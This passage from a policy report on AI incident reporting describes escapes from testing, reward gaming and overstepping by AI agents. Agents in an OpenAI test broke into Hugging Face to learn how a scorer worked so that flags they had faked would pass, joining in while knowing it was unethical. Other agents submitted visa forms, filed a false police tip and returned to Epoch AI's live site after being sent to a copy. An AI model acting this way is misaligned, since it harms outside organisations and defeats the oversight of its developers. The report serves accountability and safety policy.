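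OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. It also filed a report about an earlier incident in May, when thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a dormant German wiki. The agents filled the site with their own messages. The Commission confirmed receiving this report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis doubts that the takeover met the definition, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the property damage was slight.

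A company has reasons to report more than the law requires. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more. The Commission did not reveal when the wiki report arrived or which article it came under, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, or whether it believed it had to report at all.

OpenAI did not file a formal report about every incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covers an incident called "RubyGems", the name of a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had not received an official report. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. The missing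 report could therefore mean that OpenAI broke the law or that it reasonably concluded that the law didn't apply.

### The AI Office's investigation

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The office has also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, so it no longer has to rely entirely on what companies choose to send.

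On 14 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Five days earlier, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), she had told the Act's panel of scientific advisers that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. She named no companies in Dublin, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an investigation into agents that had hacked outside organisations.

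The investigation concerns the Hugging Face breach and the Claude models' access to three organisations during Irregular's tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says that these are requests for information and that the office had not found either company in violation. Some of the Act's scientific advisers also worried that many incidents might be going unreported.

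The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks that the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say an escaped agent has been "put into service".

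An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU, as an example. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The Code supports this view to some extent, because its reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. But companies sign the Code voluntarily, and the Code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

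Scannell's reading may well be closer to the text, but if the exemption covers everything a research model does, the law would apply least to the models that may be the most dangerous. The research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release and ran without some of the usual safeguards. Arnold and Llerena expect the problem to grow, because developers' internal models will often be more capable than their public ones.

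The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August, after the wiki takeover, the Hugging Face breach and the three intrusions by Claude models. The duty to report already existed, but the companies might dispute whether the office can penalise them for failures that ended before that date.

The Commission's position depends on an effect on the EU market. Even if the Commission wins the argument about testing, its position would not obviously cover the visa forms on the State Department's website or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, both of which affected American public bodies.

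## What do voluntary disclosure and postmortems deliver?

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from documents that no US law clearly required. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day, as Fortune reported. Both contain far more than the short statement that California's law requires. They resemble the *postmortems* that software companies have written for years, which analyse what went wrong and what will change.

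### The blameless postmortem

Software engineers took the idea of blameless postmortems from fields such as aviation and medicine, where people who fear punishment tend to hide their mistakes. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised it in a 2012 post, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. Etsy engineers who had contributed to an outage could explain what they did, saw and assumed without being punished. Allspaw reasoned that an engineer's action must have made sense to them at the time, so if the company fires them without finding out why, the next engineer may do the same thing.

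*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, sets out a standard postmortem template. The template covers the timeline, the impact, the trigger and root causes, how staff detected the problem, and what went well, what went badly and where they were lucky. Each follow-up action has a named owner and a tracking number, so that somebody can check later whether it happened. The postmortems are "blameless" for individual employees, but the company still has to answer to its customers and the courts.

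GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, published a well-known postmortem in 2017. An engineer trying to repair a secondary database had deleted the data on the main one by mistake. GitLab then found that its regular backups had been failing and that its mail system had rejected the warnings. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier. The company shared its working notes while the site was down and streamed the repair live. The postmortem left out the engineer's name and focused on why the backups had failed unnoticed.

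GitLab's customers could check much of this account because they knew what they had lost. When an AI agent enters someone's server, the owner usually has less information to check the developer's account against.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

For three years the US government had a body that could provide an outside check on such accounts. President Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board created in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its members came from government and industry. It was loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, but unlike the NTSB, it could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

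The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, from April 2024, covered how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior US officials' email. Microsoft had published an explanation of the theft in September 2023. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. The board also concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate, findings that a company is unlikely to publish about itself.

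The board's work stopped in January 2025, when the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose its own outside investigators.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI promised a technical report in its first announcement, on 21 July, and published it five weeks later. In the meantime, OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, and that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike were helping to check its understanding of what the models had done.

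OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has most of the parts of a software postmortem. It includes a list of key technical events and a plan to tighten security for research systems, monitor models' chains of thought, change training and alignment testing, and make incident response more centralised.

The report also contains damaging admissions. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). It also concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models had pursued aims their developers did not intend. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated through September, that it had first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. OpenAI therefore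 corrected its public explanation within weeks, whereas Microsoft had taken six months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI quoted essentially none of its models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. Omitting the employees' reasoning is more serious by the standards of a blameless postmortem. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, presumably for reasons such as a belief that the behaviour was harmless or pressure to finish the test. Another developer would need to know those reasons to avoid the same mistake.

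Some of the report's claims also favour OpenAI. It states in a heading that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not assess whether the cyber-misuse filters that OpenAI had switched off would have prevented the attack, which is a closely related question, but it thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. That makes OpenAI's claim plausible, though a test would provide stronger support.

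### What METR could and could not investigate

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

The researchers' access improved as they asked for more. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of which they already had. They also received the message board's contents and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. During the extra visits, they corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent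 that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

The resulting account explains why a test of hacking skills turned into an attack on a real company. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. An estimated 30 to 40% of the targets could not be exploited through the specified flaw. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these targets.

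Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

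Other developers can act on these findings, for example by removing impossible tasks from their tests or by not letting agents share a server where they can leave messages.

Hugging Face had published its own technical postmortem in July. Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on it, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. Both descriptions can be true, since a victim's logs record an intruder's actions but not what it knew.

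The investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, and the agents' actions and reasoning between 26 June and 13 July. METR did not examine:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's and other companies' systems
- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
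- whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

In July METR had said that a full independent investigation should, among other things, trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation, the kind it later got, could establish basic facts sooner.

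OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. In return, METR could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to the report's conclusions, and it wrote that OpenAI had not. This safeguard is useful because readers at least know where the gaps are. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

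The amount of evidence also limited the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of them failed to make clear that another agent's attempt to submit code to Hugging Face with stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The researchers found no specific case of the model lying to them, but could not rule it out.

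METR also depends on companies inviting it in. It acknowledges in a footnote that it knew its report could discourage developers from using outside investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, by law if necessary.

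This criticism is fair, because the excluded questions about safeguards and fixes are the most relevant to whether a similar breach could happen again. But even this limited investigation was valuable, because METR's account of the agents' motive contradicted OpenAI's first explanation, and OpenAI let METR publish the correction.

### Which of July's questions have answers?

The table summarizes the open questions that Arnold and Llerena listed in July, some of which they took from AI researcher Stephen Casper. It compares them with what OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face have since published.

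| Question | Answered? | What is now public |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was the sandbox to escape? | Largely | Agents shared a software server that did not isolate its users, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw |
| What instructions and pressures did the agents have? | Yes | They had orders to use only the specified flaw, and many had impossible tasks |
| How did the models differ from public ones? | Partly | GPT-5.6 Sol was a public model running without its cyber filters; OpenAI withheld details of the research model's training |
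| How hard was the incident to stop? | Partly | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that |
| How and when did OpenAI detect it? | Yes | A monitoring alert on 19 July led staff to make the connection the next day |
| Had there been similar incidents? | Yes | OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July |
| How quickly did OpenAI alert affected parties? | Partly | It told Hugging Face on 20 July; in its July update it did not name the other four services |
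| Was the test environment secure enough? | Yes, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards failed; METR did not assess them |
| What will change before testing resumes? | Partly | OpenAI has published a plan; METR did not assess it |
| Is any of the harm continuing? | Partly | OpenAI's page on effects on outsiders has entries up to September |
| What is still uncertain? | Partly | METR describes gaps in its data and did not study the role of training |

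OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing embarrassing answers about detection and earlier warnings. Most of these answers took five weeks, which is reasonable for a postmortem but would have been far too slow for a warning to Hugging Face. Outsiders still rely mainly on OpenAI's word about the security of the test environment and the plan to fix it.

### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's disclosures cover more incidents in less depth. In July the company reported three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. The number of runs is valuable because it shows how widely the company had searched. METR's report cannot show how common such behaviour is at OpenAI, since that question was outside its scope. But the visa forms showed that even a large search can be too narrow.

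The October account of the visa forms and the false homicide tip gives a cause and a corrective action, as a postmortem should. Anthropic had good reason to leave out the affected organisations' names, since some had asked it to, but the omission makes the account harder to check. The Philadelphia police publicly criticised the delay, and such criticism was unlikely to appear in Anthropic's own report.

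Anthropic's promised reporting criteria would help outsiders judge what the company leaves out, if it published them and someone outside the company checked how it applied them.

### Voluntary federal arrangements

The US government has started asking for such reports without requiring them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices. Practices 8 to 10 are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. A developer that followed all three would have separately told the police department, the government and the public about the false tip.

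Several of the preparatory practices also affect reporting. The agencies advise developers to set criteria and severity scores for incidents in advance, rehearse their reporting, and work with independent auditors. They also recommend that developers provide a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Hugging Face's investigators found an OpenAI server name in their evidence, which is the kind of clue outsiders could report through such a channel.

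Under the guidance, some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. Until the agencies publish severity scores, each developer decides for itself which incidents are serious enough to report.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has taken a harsher tone. Its first action followed the visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is responsible for building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems.

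The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. The demand for immediate disclosure has no stated penalty, though a company that ignored it would anger the White House and might lose government business.

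The third arrangement is an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Trump has called it "morally binding". On the day of the signing, its text was still unpublished, and Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement.

The accord originally had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by the end of the year they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the same date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes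 the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

None of these deadlines concerns incident reporting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date applies to the auditors' work. Better monitoring should still help indirectly, because a company cannot disclose an incident it hasn't found. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, which the Reuters story doesn't mention. If Faisal's report is correct, the forum could become a route for incident reports, although it represents the companies that would be reporting.

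### Fuller and faster, on the company's terms

Voluntary disclosure has worked well when companies choose it. Hugging Face warned its users three days after the break-in ended, and the UK AI Security Institute published its account within a week of its first alert. California allows 15 days for a much shorter report, which the public may never see. Voluntary accounts can also include details that lawmakers didn't think to require, such as the agents' concern about a check that didn't exist.

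The record is much worse when companies don't disclose incidents. Google said nothing publicly about the Gemini break-ins until a newspaper asked. OpenAI decided which questions METR could investigate, and Anthropic decided which of its records to search. Readers can judge only what these companies published.

Voluntary disclosure can also hurt the company that makes it. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Axios drew its headline about missed warning signs from OpenAI's own report, while Google had published no comparable document for journalists to search. The EU's AI Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had described their incidents publicly and supplied documents voluntarily. The office may be responding to severity rather than openness, since the Hugging Face breach was also the most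 serious known case. Still, a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a shorter report is safer.

A legal minimum would reduce this disadvantage, because less forthcoming competitors would also have to report. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to specify what reports must contain, and to investigate when a report leaves important questions unanswered. They argue that authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious incident. Such an agency could have asked OpenAI about its safeguards and planned fixes, which METR had agreed not to examine.

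## Which events should have to be reported, and by whom?

A law that sets a threshold for incident reports has to define which events meet it. Legislators can require a report when an agent causes harm, nearly causes harm, crosses a boundary, or shows a particular capability. Their choice can determine whether officials hear about an incident at all. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

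### Harm, boundaries, capabilities and near misses

*Harm* is the most familiar trigger. US hospitals, airlines and makers of medical devices already have to report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's central database, come from device manufacturers legally required to file them. A company can report harm only if it knows that somebody was hurt or lost money and that an agent contributed. A developer may know neither if the agent was working for a customer. Officials would also learn little from reports limited to severe harm because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, they would hear about mass deaths and enormous losses anyway.

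A *boundary* trigger applies when an agent goes beyond its limits, whether or not anyone is harmed. The federal definition of a control incident works this way. It would cover the visa forms and probably the case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Tech Policy Press reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test bed without intruding on any third party's site. The operator can usually tell from its own records what the agent did and what its limits were, so it can report before anyone has established harm or a motive.

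One weakness is that the operator sets those limits. A company that lets its agents use any means will record fewer crossings than a more careful competitor, although the federal definition reduces this problem by also counting implicit limits. Relying on those limits also leaves out damage an agent does on instructions from its user or a hijacker. A reporting law could deal with both problems by also requiring reports when an agent crosses a boundary the operator doesn't control, for example by entering or changing someone else's system without the owner's permission.

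A *capability* trigger applies when a model shows an unexpected and dangerous ability, even in a fully authorised test. This can give officials the earliest warning of any trigger. But it would miss the visa forms and the false homicide tip, since filling in a web form is an ordinary skill for an agent. It also depends on developers testing for the capability, so a company that tests less has less to report.

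Companies currently share findings about AI capabilities voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats a briefing to government about a novel capability as information sharing rather than formal incident reporting. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about "capabilities of concern", but notes that it is unclear how they use it.

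Wei and Heim define a *near miss* as an event that could have caused harm but did not, while NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an event that could have become a control incident but did not. The visa forms did no known harm, so Wei and Heim would class them as a near miss, but under the agencies' definition they look like a full control incident. A law that requires companies to report near misses therefore has to specify whether the outcome avoided is harm or a control incident.

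Under either definition, the reporter has to judge what might have happened. If OpenAI's on-call staff had thought the June alert about their agents was harmless, a duty to report near misses would not have led them to report it, though it might have made someone question that judgment.

| Trigger | What it covers | What it misses | What the reporter must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths, injuries, large losses | Escapes and intrusions that have not yet hurt anyone | That harm occurred, how serious it was, and that an agent contributed |
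| Boundary crossed | Escapes, unauthorised access, uninstructed contact with outsiders | Damage an agent does within its limits | What the agent did and what its limits were |
| Capability shown | Dangerous abilities, including those seen in authorised tests | Errors that need only ordinary skills | Test results, and what experts had expected |
| Near miss | Failures that luck or a last safeguard stopped | Events whose danger nobody recognised | What could plausibly have happened |

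### Having to know the answer before reporting

Arnold and Llerena argue that the deception clause in the state laws puts the steps in the wrong order. Governments want incident reports because developers know far more than officials about how their models behave. But under the clause, a developer has to report only after it has determined whether its model deceived it and how much danger that revealed, so a developer that has not finished investigating, or never started, has no duty to report.

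The Hugging Face breach shows how long it can take to find the answers. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so California's 15-day deadline, counted from then, would have been 4 August. METR's researchers first visited OpenAI from 29 to 31 July and returned on 5 and 15 August. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, they were still gathering evidence about the agents' behaviour 11 days after the deadline.

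Under the reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois, a developer need not be certain that an incident occurred, but a developer that has read only a few transcripts may have no belief either way.

A trigger that depends on a contested judgement also makes evasion easier. Wei and Heim describe how US car makers, when the rules on disclosing safety defects were unclear, denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems. An AI developer could sincerely dispute a charge of deception, because experts don't agree on what it means for a model to deceive.

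Arnold and Llerena would still require a report whenever an agent deceived its developer or escaped its control, but they would require reports of other incidents too. For example, a developer would have to report its agent's break-in at another company without waiting to find out whether the agent had lied. Some of these early reports would prove unimportant, but a short notice takes little effort to send and can be withdrawn.

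### What the reform proposals would add

Arnold and Llerena propose replacing the current definitions with a requirement to report whatever information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest reporting unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. They would include the theft of a model even if it harmed nobody. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, and the visa forms probably would too, because the failure was unexpected.

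This test suits legislators choosing categories better than a company deciding whether to file, because the company would have to predict what would surprise other people. The test also favors events that researchers can learn from, and they learn less from the tenth false tip to a police department than from the first. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events may become less important to report once experts understand them, but the department that receives the tenth tip still needs to be warned.

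In GovAI's September brief, Zaheed Kara proposes widening the duty to cover near misses, and also incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. The second addition matters at least as much as the first, since the main incidents of 2026 came from tests. Internal use is also a growing concern. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes on its page for *Scaling Securely* that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. It proposes a single standard for reporting the risks of internal use that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice.

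GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve. Without them, a boundary trigger could fail because the record of a crossing may no longer be in the logs.

In the industries Wei and Heim studied, some reporting systems invite reports of any possible problem, some list the types of event that count, and others set thresholds based on outcomes, system behaviour or breaches of procedure. Wei and Heim consider it unclear which approach suits AI and do not recommend one definition. A list gives companies the most certainty, but one written in 2025 would probably not have included an AI model inventing a homicide. A short list with a general clause for similar events would be less predictable but would take longer to go out of date.

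They also separate incidents from *issues*, which are flaws that have not yet led to an event. The internet access that Irregular left open by mistake was an issue until Gemini used it. Some issues are visible only to experts, so they may need a separate reporting channel.

### Would officials receive too many reports?

Critics expect broad reporting duties to produce a lot of paperwork and little insight. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for developers and deployers, and that disclosure mandates sometimes backfire by producing information nobody can use. He prefers to concentrate on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. The same article mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had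 only asked it to check prices. The agent crossed a boundary, but the incident is too minor to require a report to the government.

Suppose agents complete one million runs a day and cross a boundary in one run out of every 100,000. If each crossing had to be reported, that would make ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. Anthropic's rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs would instead imply about 21 reports a day, and the UK AI Security Institute's rate of ten in 122 would imply about 82,000, although its exercise was far harder than ordinary work. Including near misses could add many more, since Wei and Heim cite one healthcare estimate that they happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

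Officials need severity tiers, with brief notices for most events and full reports for a few. An office could handle ten short notices a day, but not ten thorough investigations. The US aviation reporting system run by NASA has averaged more than 100 notices a day since 1975. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of model access, so ten inquiries of that size a day would use about $4 million worth, not counting investigators' pay.

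California's law and the EU Code already vary their reporting deadlines by severity, and they could vary the required contents of reports too. Arnold and Llerena would apply a wide definition to reports of only a few lines and keep the narrow categories in today's laws for more demanding disclosures. If one of the ten daily crossings in the example affected an outsider, it would need its own prompt notice, and the other nine could go into a periodic summary.

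Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. She would let them choose whether to report near misses and operational failures.

Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. When the US railway regulator copied aviation's successful system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. This supports GovAI's case for making near-miss reports compulsory. However, the safety researchers Wei and Heim cite agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

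Periodic reports would reduce the burden further. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise minor events, which spares engineers from writing reports during an emergency. These summaries should include the number of runs the company examined. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation because governments collect accident data and know how safe it is to fly per mile. Without a similar rate for agents, the company that searches hardest for incidents will look the most dangerous.

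A summary can also omit important details. For example, "twenty unauthorised form submissions" would not show that the forms were visa applications. A periodic report would also come too late for anyone who needed to act, so it can't replace a notice to the affected party.

Even with tiers and summaries, companies can avoid having to report by not looking for risks and incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer or worse ones. Companies likewise have a reason to monitor less if they must report only what they detect and the law sets no minimum standard for monitoring.

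Because nobody knows the right thresholds yet, Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to adjust them, for example by dropping an event that has become routine or adding one that legislators did not foresee. But leaving the definition to an agency can delay the whole scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, warns that four years after Congress passed its cyber-incident law for critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Congress or a state could avoid that delay by writing a usable definition into the statute and letting the agency amend it later.

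### Developer, deployer, evaluator or victim?

The state AI laws require only developers to report incidents. This has some advantages, because developers are few, have the staff to investigate, and can notice the same failure among many customers. But the deployer often hears of a problem first. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer, and 10% to a government agency. A person harmed by a bank's agent will probably complain to the bank, which has no duty under these laws to tell the model's developer.

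A deployer could be required only to tell the affected party and the developer what happened, leaving the developer to report to the government. Breach law already divides the work in a similar way between companies that process data and those that control it. A small business could email its supplier more easily than it could produce a root cause analysis. US officials have not settled the question. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified.

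Evaluators, who test models for developers, fit poorly into this division. They are deployers when they run the agents themselves, but sometimes they design a test for somebody else. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular regarded the breaches involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue. Irregular was probably the first able to see that the incidents had a common cause, but the public had to piece this together from four companies' statements.

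An evaluator with its own duty to notify affected companies would not have to wait for its clients to decide. But evaluators depend on those clients for work and may have signed confidentiality agreements with them, and Irregular would also have been reporting a fault in its own test. A legal duty would therefore probably work better than expecting evaluators to volunteer.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to insert commands into its database and impersonate its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they recognised it as a copy and twice found their way back to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted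 exploits on our website* confirms that the agents accessed no private data.

The evaluator and the victim published their accounts on the same day. Neely thinks the evaluator was candid because it knew the victim would publish, and concedes that two reports are weak evidence. The explanation is plausible, but it applies only where the victim knows what happened, which the State Department did not. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators should obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

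The system should therefore accept reports from victims without relying on them. These reports can still add useful information. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that US aviation systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed. Duplicate reports of an agent incident could be equally useful. A single office could receive all reports and pass them on, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies.

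### Open-weight models

None of this works well if the developer can't monitor the agent. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its weights, and run it on their own computers. The developer receives no logs and may never learn of an incident. The memo that New York's governor issued when signing the RAISE Act, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, partly accounts for this by allowing a developer's incident report to describe the developer's limitations if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. But a developer that never learns of an incident won't file a report.

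Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to span the whole deployment supply chain. This could include the business that uses the agent, the maker of the software that connects the model to its tools, and perhaps the company that rents out the computers. They also argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to an agent's risk, which depends more on how autonomously the agent acts, where it works and what tools it has. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread. Models small enough to run this way may well fall below the threshold in the state laws.

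A reporting duty on deployers would reach a company that runs an open-weight agent in its accounts department, but not a criminal who has no intention of reporting or a hobbyist who has never heard of the law. In these cases, outsiders have to look for traces of incidents. The research organisation Transluce publishes such findings in its *Incident Investigations*. In October its volunteers described agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that had tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark tests, but did not establish that any had succeeded. In another case, they could identify neither the model nor its operator. A reporting office should be able to accept a report like that without the name of the responsible party.

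### Incidents involving several companies' agents

When agents from different companies cause an incident together, each company may see only a harmless part of it. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one incident. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. They also want confidential channels for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents, because there may be no single provider responsible.

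For a sudden event such as a crash, a duty to report based on the event's effect would help. Every company whose agent took part could report what its own agent did, without first working out whose agent was to blame, and the receiving office could combine the accounts. This would work only if companies kept compatible records with accurate times.

Gradual harm is harder to cover with a reporting rule. Fernández Ashman and colleagues give the example of Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms began reacting to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. No algorithm needed to break a rule or show a remarkable ability, and there was no single moment when a company could have recognised an incident or a near miss. Each seller's records would have shown only its own prices. An authority could have seen the pattern, but only by collecting every seller's prices itself rather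 than waiting for an incident report.

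## How soon should each notice be given?

A disclosure law has to set reporting deadlines as well as define which events count as incidents. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a good test of any proposed deadline because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament in November 2026. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency whose server its agent had entered. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for about two-thirds of that time, so a deadline counted from the day it found out would have left most of the delay in place.

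### The Medicare portal, from June to September

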